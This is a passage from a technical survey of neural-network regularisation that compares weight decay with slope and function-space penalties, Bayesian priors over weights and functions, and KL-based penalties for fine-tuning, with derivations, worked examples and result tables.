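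Computing J exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each output. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C outputs, and estimate ‖J‖² as C·‖∂(v·f)/∂x‖². This takes one backward pass and equals ‖J‖² on average. For example, if a network has two outputs and the rows of J are (3, 0) and (0, 1), then ‖J‖² = 10. The estimate ranges from 2 to 18 depending on v, and averages 10. In Hoffman and colleagues' tests with batches of 100 images, a single v per image gave nearly the same accuracy as the exact penalty and took about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary training. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compared several such estimators on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and also settled on a single random projection.

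Training on noisy inputs has almost the same effect as a slope penalty, a result that goes back to Bishop in 1995. Take one example (x, y) with a single output, and write r = f(x) − y for the error, g for the gradient ∇ₓf(x) and H for the matrix of second derivatives. Add noise ε whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². By Taylor expansion, for small noise,

f(x + ε) − y ≈ r + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

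Now square this and average over the noise. The average of g·ε is zero, the average of (g·ε)² is σ²‖g‖², and the average of εᵀHε is σ²·tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along each input. Leaving out terms of order σ⁴,

E(f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ r² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²·r·tr(H)

Here r² is the ordinary loss and σ²‖g‖² is a slope penalty with strength σ². As *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) notes in its version of this derivation, the remaining term is zero when the network fits the data, because r is then zero. In a ReLU network, H is zero except at the kinks, so the term is also zero away from them.

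For f(x) = x² with x = 1, y = 1 and σ = 0.1, the slope is 2, so the formula predicts an added loss of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The exact value is 0.0403. If the label is 0.5 instead, the term with r adds another 0.01. Noise is therefore not purely a slope penalty when errors are large, as they are early in training.

Adding noise to the inputs also penalises the function a short distance from the data points. The neuron max(0, x − 1) has slope zero at x = 0.9, so a slope penalty at that input is zero. With label 0 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the noise sometimes pushes the input past the kink at x = 1, and the average squared loss is about 0.00075.

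*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) shows that input noise acts as a penalty on squared second derivatives when the objective is suitably regularised, but not when it is a plain loss. For example, if the objective includes a slope penalty evaluated at noisy inputs, the gradient there is roughly g + Hε. Its average squared length is ‖g‖² + σ²‖H‖², where the first term penalises slope and the second penalises curvature.

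### The distance the function moves at each step

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few per cent from a few hundred inputs. As their image classifier trained, its function changed less and less for a given change in the weights. The ratio of the two changes settled at about the time the test error stopped improving, although both the weights and the function kept changing. In networks without batch normalisation, the function changed less with each successive pass through the data when they used weight decay, and more when they didn't.

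SGD takes small steps in weight space. If small steps help networks generalise, Benjamin and colleagues reasoned, then limiting the steps in function space as well should help more. Their method, Hilbert-constrained gradient descent (HCGD), looks for the step Δθ that minimises

∇L(θ)·Δθ + λ·E|f_θ(x) − f_{θ+Δθ}(x)|²

The method starts from the usual SGD step, Δθ = −η∇L(θ). It compares the network's outputs before and after this proposed step on a second batch of inputs, then shifts Δθ slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. One correction was often enough, and with one correction each step takes five passes through the network, compared with two for SGD.

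HCGD is closely related to Amari's older *natural gradient* method. If the penalty measures the change in the network's output distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then for small steps it is approximately (λ/2)·ΔθᵀFΔθ. Here F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the output distribution responds to each combination of weight changes. The best step is then −F⁻¹∇L(θ)/λ, which for λ = 1 is the natural gradient step. HCGD instead penalises a difference in outputs and avoids inverting F, which has a row and a column for every weight.

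With a single training example, let s be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and u the change in the output. For small steps, the ideal step minimises s·u + λu², which gives u = −s/(2λ). The weights don't appear in this formula, so the ideal step moves the output of the neuron from the first section equally far under both of its equivalent weight settings, whereas SGD moved it nearly seventeen times as far under one as under the other. HCGD's single correction only approximates the ideal step.

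HCGD limits how much each step changes the function, so after enough steps the network can still reach a very complicated function. In a small network on MNIST, SGD kept changing the function long after the test error had levelled off. Under HCGD the function settled, even though the weights kept drifting.

The gains in accuracy were mixed. Benjamin and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tuned the step size for SGD. At that step size, HCGD did better than SGD early on but no better at the end. At three times the step size, its test accuracy was marginally higher than SGD's. On a task in which a recurrent network reads the pixels of a digit one at a time in scrambled order, HCGD did better than SGD but worse than Adam. Adding the same correction to Adam improved its results. These tests show that limiting how far the function moves can help some optimisers,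 but they don't include a comparison with weight decay. Limiting the same distance from a fixed earlier model can also keep a fine-tuned network close to its starting point, as in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025).

### What a function penalty costs

As the previous section explained, the exact norm of a deep network's function is NP-hard to compute. The depth-4 network with which Rannen Triki and colleagues proved this encodes a logical formula in spikes of the form

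(1/ε)·[max(0, x + ε) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − ε)]

which equal 1 at x = 0 and vanish further than ε from it. One layer of spikes tests whether each input is close to 0 (false) or close to 1 (true). The next layer checks each clause of the formula, and the last checks that all the clauses hold together.

Later results show that fewer layers are enough. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers that is nonzero only where the original output is positive. So function norms are NP-hard to compute even with two hidden layers.

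Finding the steepest slope of a network's function is no easier. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding it exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues report that, with two hidden layers, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. The obvious method checks every linear piece of the function, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do essentially better.

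These theorems concern the worst case for computing exact answers or finding the single steepest point. Averages are much easier to estimate. For example, if a formula has 30 variables and exactly one solution, and ε = ¼, the network's output is nonzero on less than one part in 10¹⁸ of the inputs between 0 and 1. A million uniform random samples would almost certainly miss that region. But the output never exceeds 1, so the average squared output is also below 10⁻¹⁸, and an estimate of zero is accurate enough for a training penalty.

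The more serious practical problem is that a sampled penalty acts only on the inputs chosen for it. Suppose the training points are again (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a function stays at 0 until x = 0.4, rises with slope 5 to reach 1 at x = 0.6, and stays there. Its slope is zero at both training inputs, while the straight line f(x) = x has slope 1 at both, so a slope penalty at the training inputs favours the sudden jump. Weight decay on a network with one hidden layer favours the line, because the jump has a representation cost of 10 and the line has a cost of 2. Sampling slopes evenly between the two points would also favour the line, since the average squared slope is 5 for the jump and 1 for the line.

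For classification, we may want a function that is flat around each example and changes quickly in between, because this keeps the boundary between classes away from the examples. Hoffman and colleagues plotted slices through the input space of a digit classifier and found that weight decay made the class regions less ragged but didn't necessarily enlarge them, whereas the slope penalty enlarged them.

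A lower slope at the training inputs also doesn't guarantee a lower slope elsewhere. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) trained networks with normalised weights on 5,000 MNIST digits, without a slope penalty. Deeper networks had a lower maximum slope at the training images but a higher one at the test images.

### Comparisons with weight decay

The first tests of the output penalty used very small training sets. Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2016), in *Stochastic Function Norm Regularization of Deep Networks*, reported clear gains over the usual regularisers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with few examples. Rannen Triki and colleagues then trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on ten random subsets of 100 MNIST digits. Their penalty did better than dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) or batch normalisation. Combining it with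 dropout worked better still, but batch normalisation seemed to cancel its effect. All the networks in that comparison also had weight decay, so it shows what the penalty adds to weight decay, not whether it can replace it. The researchers fixed the regularisation strength at 0.01 throughout instead of tuning it.

Rannen Triki and colleagues' larger test used ENet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Training on 500 images instead of all 2,975 lowered its score from 60.77% to 47.15%, and adding the output penalty raised it. But the penalty used unlabelled images from a separate set of 20,000, which the baseline didn't have. A standard method for learning from unlabelled images gave no gain here, so they attribute the gain to the penalty, though they acknowledge that other methods might make better use of the extra images.

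Sokolić and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They trained the same networks with either weight decay or the exact slope penalty, and chose the strength of each on a separate validation set. Hoffman and colleagues later compared the two penalties on LeNet. The accuracies on MNIST, in per cent, were:

| Network | Training images | Weight decay | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network (2016) | 1,000 | 94.00 | 96.03 |
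| Four-layer convolutional network (2016) | 5,000 | 97.59 | 98.20 |
| Four-layer convolutional network (2016) | 20,000 | 98.60 | 99.00 |
| Four-layer convolutional network (2016) | 50,000 | 99.10 | 99.35 |
| LeNet (2019) | 10 | 49.9 | 49.3 |
| LeNet (2019) | 100 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| LeNet (2019) | 300 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| LeNet (2019) | 60,000 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

In the 2016 results, the gain from the slope penalty shrinks from 2 points to a quarter of a point as the training set grows from 1,000 to 50,000 images. But the share of errors it removes on this task falls only from about a third to 28%. The exact penalty made each batch take ten times as long.

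The 2019 results show no clear advantage for the slope penalty at any size. This is surprising because the tuning, if anything, favoured the penalty. Hoffman and colleagues chose its strength for accuracy and for robustness to noise, but took the strength of weight decay from a reference implementation. The two experiments also differ in architecture and training schedule, and they do not show which difference matters.

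Hoffman and colleagues also measured the slopes on the full training set, where the size of the Jacobian was 32.9 without regularisation, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the slope penalty. Weight decay had already removed most of the steepness, and the slope penalty's further fourfold reduction brought no extra accuracy. It did make the network more robust to random noise and to adversarial changes, which are small changes designed to fool it. But weight decay was slightly more accurate on digits from a different collection, at 83.3% against 81.3%.

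Weight decay reduces slopes by different amounts under different optimisers. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) studied it under K-FAC, an optimiser that approximates the natural gradient. With K-FAC, weight decay penalises the squared norm of the Jacobian in linear networks whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In non-linear classifiers this held only approximately, but K-FAC with weight decay still reduced the Jacobian norm considerably.

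Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to the training set, removed much of the slope penalty's benefit. Sokolić and colleagues trained ResNet18 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with a layer-by-layer version of the penalty that needs less computation. Without augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy from 28.29% to 35.69%. With random cropping and colour changes, the penalty raised accuracy only from 46.75% to 47.51%. They compared the penalty only with the same network without it, so the results are little evidence of how it compares with weight decay.

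More recent comparisons cover more tasks but use small networks. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, trained fully connected networks with two or three hidden layers on eight data sets of images, text, tables and heart recordings, with four activation functions and five random starts each. Average accuracy was 76.27% without regularisation, 76.37% with weight decay and 76.36% with a penalty on the derivative of the loss. Neither regulariser raised average accuracy much, and their near-tie may be partly because the derivative penalty fades as the network fits its training data.

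Martnishn's own penalty, DREG, did best, at 76.70%. For ReLU networks, it adds up the squared incoming weights of only those neurons that are active on each input. Rescaling a neuron changes this sum, so DREG is closer to a selective weight decay than to a function-space penalty. It beat the average of the alternatives by 1.29 points on 3,500 digits, 40% of them with corrupted labels, and by less than 0.1 points on 87,553 heart recordings.

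Martnishn used one fixed strength for DREG and does not describe tuning weight decay, though tuning can matter a good deal. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) tried twelve weight decay strengths on CIFAR-10, with only a tenth of the images at high resolution. A vision transformer was considerably more sensitive to the strength than a convolutional network, and did best near 0.05. A single default value can therefore put weight decay at a disadvantage in one architecture but not another.

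Function penalties are just as sensitive to their design. *Operator-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) added two penalties based on function norms, with the same strength, to a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits without weight decay. One raised test accuracy and the other lowered it. Kladny and colleagues, by contrast, tuned every method separately, and with little training data PENEX matched established regularisers and sometimes beat them. But PENEX also replaces the usual classification loss, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from penalising the outputs.

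## Bayesian priors over weights and over functions

Penalties on weights and on functions both have a Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty expresses how plausible each network seemed before anyone saw the data. Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible answers. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each answer, and rescales the product to sum to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

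### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Suppose that each label equals the network's output plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and that each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Bayes' rule then gives

−log p(θ | data) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²/(2σ²) + ‖θ‖²/(2τ²) + constant

Multiplying by 2σ²/n turns the first term into the average squared error L(θ) and the second into a multiple of the sum of squared weights:

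L(θ) + (σ²/(nτ²))·‖θ‖²

Training with a sum-of-squares penalty of strength λ = σ²/(nτ²) looks for the most probable weights, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (Grosse, 2022) describes it as probably the simplest and least computationally demanding way to train a Bayesian network. With σ = 0.1, τ = 1 and 100 examples, λ is 0.0001. With 1,000 examples it is ten times smaller, because the same prior should have less influence when there is more data.

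People often choose the prior because it makes the computation easy, as Cinquin and Bamler (2024) point out in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*. The equivalence therefore doesn't mean that anyone believes the prior.

### From random weights to random functions

Any prior over weights implies a prior over functions, because the randomly drawn weights determine which function the network computes. For most networks nobody has a usable formula for this prior over functions, though one can sample weights many times and count the functions that come out. Very wide networks are an exception. Neal showed in 1995 that, under certain assumptions, the functions of a wide network with one hidden layer follow a Gaussian process, a result that *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019)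 calls classic. Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2018.

A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It arises here from the central limit theorem. For a fixed input x, the network's output is a sum of h terms aᵢ·max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ). If the aᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance 1/h, the terms are small and independent, so their sum is close to normal when h is large. The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs together. The architecture then affects the distribution only through the *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs.

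When w and b are standard normal, the outputs at x = 0 and x = 0.1 have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation falls to 0.76 between x = 0 and x = 1, and to 0.37 between x = 0 and x = 10. A wide random network is therefore likely to give similar outputs for similar inputs before any training. Sun and colleagues note that a given architecture leads to a particular kernel, but it isn't clear how to design an architecture that gives a desired kernel.

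### The most probable weights and the most probable function

The smallest example of the difference between the two priors is the model f(x) = a·w·x, whose weights a and w are independent and standard normal. The function depends only on the slope s = aw. Up to a constant, the negative log density of the weights is ½(a² + w²), the same penalty that weight decay puts on a single neuron. If we optimise over the weights, the smallest penalty for a slope of s is therefore |s|.

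But the prior on the weights also implies a density for s itself, which adds up every pair that gives that slope:

p(s) = ∫ φ(w)·φ(s/w)·(1/|w|) dw = K₀(|s|)/π

where φ is the standard normal density and K₀ is a modified Bessel function, which falls steadily from infinity at zero. K₀(1) is 0.421 and K₀(2) is 0.114. Going from s = 1 to s = 2 therefore costs 1 when we optimise over weights, but log(0.421/0.114) ≈ 1.31 under the density of slopes. From 0.1 to 1 the costs are 0.9 and 1.75, and from 10 to 11 they are 1 and 1.05. The density penalises the slope more because small slopes come from many more pairs of weights. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the output of a deep ReLU network at a fixed input also has a prior of this general kind, a mixture of normal distributions of different widths. In the example, the width is |w|.

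The gap grows with the number of neurons. Let f(x) = (a₁w₁ + … + a_h w_h)·x, where each aᵢ has variance 1/h, as in the Gaussian-process limit, and each wᵢ has variance 1. For large h the slope s is close to standard normal, so going from s = 0 to s = 1 adds about ½ to the negative log density of the slope. The negative log density of the weights is, up to a constant, ½ Σ(h·aᵢ² + wᵢ²), and its minimum for a given slope s is √h·|s|. With 10,000 neurons, the same change in slope therefore adds 100. The most probable weights then give an almost flat function unless the data are very strong, although about 92% of random draws from the prior have a slope above 0.1 in absolute value. In practice people tune λ instead of deriving it from a prior, which hides this mismatch.

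The example also connects with the results on representation cost, because the same prior over weights can lead to two different kinds of regularisation. If we average predictions over the posterior, a very wide network behaves as a Gaussian process, which is a kernel method. If we keep only the most probable weights, we penalise a version of the path norm, which no kernel method can reproduce.

### Correcting the change of variables

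In 1993 Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, worked out how to search for the most probable function instead. Where different weights give different functions, at least locally, the densities are related by

p(f) = p(θ)/D(θ)

where D(θ) measures how far the network's outputs spread out when the weights vary a little. If a region of weights maps to a narrow range of functions, D is small and the density of those functions is high. To find the most probable function, one has to add log D(θ) to the usual penalised loss.

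The correction can reverse the effect of weight decay. In Wolpert's example, a network's output for a given input is tanh(w), and the prior on w is proportional to exp(−0.2w²). Before any data are seen, the most probable weight is 0, giving an output of 0. The corrected penalty is 0.2w² − 2·log cosh(w), which is lowest near w = ±5, where the output is ±0.9999. The prior density of outputs there is about 37 times as high as at 0, because tanh squeezes a wide range of large weights into a tiny range of outputs. With few examples and no weight decay, the correction favours large weights so strongly that the loss has no minimum.

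Wolpert points out that averaging functions over the posterior avoids the problem, because the average is the same whether we compute it over weights or over functions. One could hide the correction by redefining the prior, but this would change the average.

Some weight settings also have D = 0, which makes the density infinite. If a hidden neuron's outgoing weight is zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. Wolpert saw this as an argument for removing neurons and inputs and for sharing weights. He also warned that the prior must shrink to zero at such points, because otherwise the most probable function won't depend on the data.

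The two-weight model has the same flaw, because K₀ is infinite at zero. Suppose we observe y = 2 at x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The most probable weights give a slope of 1.75. The posterior density of the slope has a peak near 1.68 and an infinitely high spike at 0, so strictly speaking the most probable function is f = 0. Yet slopes within 0.01 of zero together hold only about 0.02% of the posterior probability, so the point of highest density need not be near much of the probability.

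Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, generalised Wolpert's correction. Their objective, to be maximised, is

log p(data | θ) + log p(θ) − ½·log det E[G(x)ᵀG(x)]

where G(x) contains the derivatives of the network's output at x with respect to every weight, and the average E runs over inputs that the user chooses. The last term rewards functions that change little when the weights change, so it also favours flat minima.

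Qiu and colleagues tested the method on sums of 200 sine and cosine waves with coefficients tanh(θᵢ), where each θᵢ came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. It had lower test error than the usual approach over a wide range of sample sizes. With few samples, the most probable weights fitted the noise almost exactly, whereas the training error of the most probable function stayed around 0.1, the true noise level. But they had generated the data from the same prior that the method used. Under that prior, about 92% of the coefficients have an absolute value above 0.76, and the correction also pushes coefficients away from zero.

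Qiu and colleagues give several reasons for caution:

- The most probable function need not predict best. When they assumed ten times the true noise, the correction overwhelmed the data and the method underfitted badly, while the usual approach changed little.
- If a network has a symmetry, the density is infinite at every weight setting that the symmetry leaves in place. Swapping two identical neurons is such a case, so almost all neural networks have these meaningless optima. Adding a small constant to the matrix before taking the determinant removes them.
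- The most probable function is not always closer to the posterior average. In a model with two bumps, it was closer than the function of the most probable weights only when the prior was wide.
- The exact determinant is far too expensive for large networks.

To reduce the computation, Qiu and colleagues showed that when the added constant is large, the correction becomes a penalty on how much the outputs change when a little random noise is added to the weights. The resulting method, L-MAP, had a lower error than the usual approach on seven of eight regression data sets, for instance 0.261 against 0.272 on Concrete. The two performed almost equally on image classification, where a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 reached 96.4% accuracy with L-MAP and 96.3% without it. Calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy, improved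 a little more, with the error falling from 2.6% to 2.1%.

The usual approach of choosing the most probable weights is also flawed, because reparameterising the weights can make any setting the most probable. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, since nobody changes the parameterisation during training and people developed today's networks and training methods with the standard one.

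### Approximating the posterior over functions

Averaging over the posterior avoids the change-of-variables problem, but a network has far too many weights to do it exactly. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, chosen to maximise

E_q[log p(data | f)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards functions that fit the data. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior p, which is the average of log(q/p) under q. Without it, q would collapse onto the weights that fit the data best. In the standard method, Bayes by Backprop, q and p are both distributions over weights, and q gives each weight its own mean and variance.

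Sun and colleagues instead made q and p distributions over functions, so that the prior could be any random function from which one can draw samples. They proved that the divergence between two random functions is the largest divergence one can find between their values at any finite set of inputs. Searching for the worst set didn't work well, because it tended to lie close to the training data and left the prior with no influence elsewhere. Their algorithm therefore uses random sets. At each step it

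1. draws a batch of training examples and some random inputs from the region where predictions matter;
2. samples weights from q and computes the outputs at all these inputs;
3. estimates how the divergence between these outputs and the prior's values changes with q;
4. adjusts the means and variances of the weights to improve the fit and reduce the divergence.

Sun and colleagues trained a network on 20 noisy points from the wave 2·sin(4x), with a gap in the middle, using a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel as the prior. The network continued the wave beyond the data, much as exact inference with that Gaussian process did. Bayes by Backprop couldn't fit the points. With its penalty weakened a thousandfold, it fitted them but made no sensible predictions outside them.

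On small regression benchmarks, the method had lower test error than Bayes by Backprop on Boston (2.38 against 3.17) and Yacht (0.61 against 1.17), but slightly higher error on Wine (0.673 against 0.643). It was also less affected by network width in a set of decision tasks where an algorithm has to learn which action gives the most reward. Performance on these tasks was measured by regret, which is the reward lost through bad choices, scaled so that random choice scores 100. Widening a hidden layer from 50 to 500 neurons raised the average regret of Bayes by Backprop from 52.7 to 66.2, while average regret with the prior over functions went from 41.9 to 41.3.

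### When the divergence is infinite

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, showed that the divergence Sun and colleagues set out to approximate is usually infinite. A divergence is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under the prior. For example, a model that can only compute f(x) = θx, with a random θ, always satisfies f(2) = 2f(1). Under a typical Gaussian process prior, the two values can vary separately, so this relation has probability zero and the divergence at the inputs 1 and 2 is infinite. At x = 1 alone, the divergence can be finite and even small.

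A network has more weights than this model, but still a finite number, so its outputs at enough inputs must satisfy some exact relation too. Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence between a network and any non-degenerate Gaussian process is infinite in both directions, for deep networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations. It is also infinite between two ReLU networks that each have one hidden layer but differ in width. If the prior and q use the same architecture, however, the divergence over functions is at most the divergence over weights, so it is finite whenever the divergence over weights is finite.

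Sun and colleagues knew that the divergence could be infinite, and argued that using a fixed, finite number of inputs still gives a useful training objective. It can, but the number of inputs is then part of the regulariser and doesn't only affect accuracy, because adding more inputs doesn't bring the penalty closer to any finite value. Burt and colleagues also stress that a network can approximate a Gaussian process well, but they object to using this divergence to measure how well it does so.

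One fix is to derive the prior over functions from a prior over the same network's weights, as in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). This makes the divergence finite but brings back the problem of choosing a sensible prior over weights. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) instead replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other and can be finite even when the divergence is not.

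Cinquin and Bamler keep the divergence but add a small constant γ to the variances of both distributions. For example, in two dimensions, if q is standard normal in one direction and has no spread in the other, and the prior is standard normal in both, the ordinary divergence is infinite. With γ = 0.01 it is 1.8, and with γ = 10⁻¹⁰ it is 11.0. It is finite for every positive γ but grows as γ shrinks, so γ is a modelling choice too. Cinquin and Bamler fixed γ at 10⁻¹⁰ and report that the method works over a wide range of γ. On eleven regression data sets, it had the best average rank among six ways of training Bayesian networks, just ahead of Sun and colleagues' method.

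Newer work mostly builds in this compatibility from the start. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) states the general requirement that the family of approximations must be compatible with the reference distribution for the divergence to stay finite. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, meet it by constructing the prior and the posterior in the same way. They draw a function from the prior, replace its values at a few chosen inputs, and adjust its values at other inputs according to how strongly the prior correlates them with the replaced values. The two distributions differ only in the replacement values, so the penalty is an ordinary divergence between two distributions over those few values. However, the prior constructed this way only approximates the intended one. With enough samples it has the same mean and covariance,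 but not necessarily the same shape otherwise. Ortega and colleagues describe their results as "broadly competitive" with existing methods.

Other researchers change the network so that random weights produce the functions they want. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) learns the activation functions as well, and can then match a chosen prior over functions with a single wide hidden layer. To predict molecular properties, *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) first trains a network to reproduce random functions from a reference process. It then freezes that network and trains a second one. Penalising the second network's weights controls how far predictions can move from the frozen network's.

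### A penalty that practitioners can add

Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, derived a simpler method for ordinary image classifiers, which they call function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB). It trains a single network and needs no divergence between random functions. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of unlabelled "context" images in addition to the training batch. A frozen copy of the network, with random or pretrained weights, turns each context image into a list of features. If H is the table of these features, the penalty is

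(τ_f/2)·Σₖ fₖᵀK⁻¹fₖ + (τ_θ/2)·‖θ‖², with K = HHᵀ + I

where fₖ lists the trained network's scores for class k on the context images. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The first is, up to a constant, minus the log probability of the scores under a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance K/τ_f.

In Bayesian terms, Rudner and colleagues act as if they had observed a score of zero for every class at each context image. The posterior given this imaginary data then serves as the prior for the real data. Scores of zero give every class the same probability, so the prior favours networks that assign close to equal probabilities to the classes on the context images.

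K makes this penalty different from the plain output penalty of Rannen Triki and colleagues. Suppose the frozen network has the same single feature, equal to 1, for two context images. Then K has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and fᵀK⁻¹f is 2/3 for scores (1, 1) and 2 for scores (1, −1). A sum of squares would be 2 for both. The penalty therefore discourages different outputs for images that the frozen network treats as similar, so it encourages a kind of smoothness that depends on the frozen network's features.

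Rudner and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They compared FS-EB with standard training with weight decay, and tuned both methods. In the table, detection is the chance that the network is less certain about a random image from an unrelated data set than about a random test image, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Data set | Share of training data | Measure (per cent) | Weight decay | FS-EB |
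|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | Accuracy | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | Accuracy | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | Accuracy | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | Calibration error | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | Detection | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | Accuracy | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | Calibration error | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | Detection | 94.9 | 99.9 |

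The gain in accuracy is large only when training data are scarce, as with slope penalties in Sokolić and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar images, FS-EB was less accurate than weight decay (86.8% against 88.0%) but better calibrated. Averaging several independently trained networks helped weight decay more than FS-EB, bringing them to 96.0% and 95.8% respectively on CIFAR-10. Rudner and colleagues suspect that the more informative prior makes the networks too similar to one another. A gradient step on CIFAR-10 took 137 milliseconds with FS-EB and 55 without.

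FS-EB also used context images that the baseline didn't have. These were photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) for CIFAR-10 and handwritten Japanese characters for FashionMNIST. When Rudner and colleagues used only the CIFAR-10 training images as context, detection fell to 92.1%, slightly below the baseline. With blurred and otherwise altered training images, detection was 99.9%, so extra data aren't essential, but the network needs some inputs that differ from its training set. On FashionMNIST, even the training images alone gave 97.6%.

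### What a good test score shows about the prior

A method's score on new data depends on the prior, the network, the approximation and the inputs where it applies the penalty. Burt and colleagues separated some of these factors by using Bayesian linear regression, where one can compute the exact posterior. All the approximations they tried overfitted to some extent. On the Boston and Concrete datasets, the version closest to Sun and colleagues' method was much further from the true posterior than a version that used the exact divergence at random inputs. Burt and colleagues warn that poor inference can give good test results when the model is wrong, because the two errors can offset each other.

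Cinquin and Bamler's results call for similar caution. They treat exact Gaussian processes as the gold standard for a Gaussian-process prior, and could run one on five of their eleven regression data sets. On four of those five, their network gave the test data a higher probability than the Gaussian process did, by a wide margin on Energy (a log-likelihood of 1.32 against −0.21). The prior alone can't explain why the network beat exact inference with such a prior, so some of the gain must come from the network, the approximation or how they fitted the remaining settings.

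In another test they modelled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements, using a prior that encoded the physics of fluids. The network's squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.034 for a similar method with a prior over weights and 0.013 for the exact Gaussian process. This is better evidence for the prior, since the exact Gaussian process followed it most closely and also predicted best.

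The choice of inputs where the prior is applied matters as much for these methods as for FS-EB. With the same Gaussian-process prior, Cinquin and Bamler's network was 85.3% accurate at telling FashionMNIST images from unfamiliar ones when they applied the prior at random noise images, and 99.7% when they applied it at images of handwritten characters.

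## Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point, in weights or in outputs

Most of the penalties described so far pull the weights, outputs or slopes towards zero, which is a poor target for a network that already does something useful. Developers often take a model trained on a large general data set and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a new task. This can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the model gets better at the new task but loses abilities it had before. A penalty on the distance from the starting model, measured in weights or in outputs, can discourage this.

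### Two measures of distance

The simplest penalty in weight space is λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting weights. It is weight decay that pulls the weights toward θ₀ instead of zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested this penalty on image classifiers under the name L²-SP. The penalty added less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step.

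In function space, the usual penalty is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, this time between the two models' output distributions and averaged over chosen inputs. For a given input, let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the fine-tuned and the starting model assign to output y. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose the starting model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence, with the fine-tuned model first, is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.044, so the order matters. Putting the fine-tuned model first gives the *reverse* KL, which rises steeply when that model starts producing words to which the starting model gave almost no probability. If the starting probabilities are 0.999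 and 0.001 and fine-tuning makes them equal, the reverse KL is 2.76, while the *forward* KL, with the starting model first, is 0.69.

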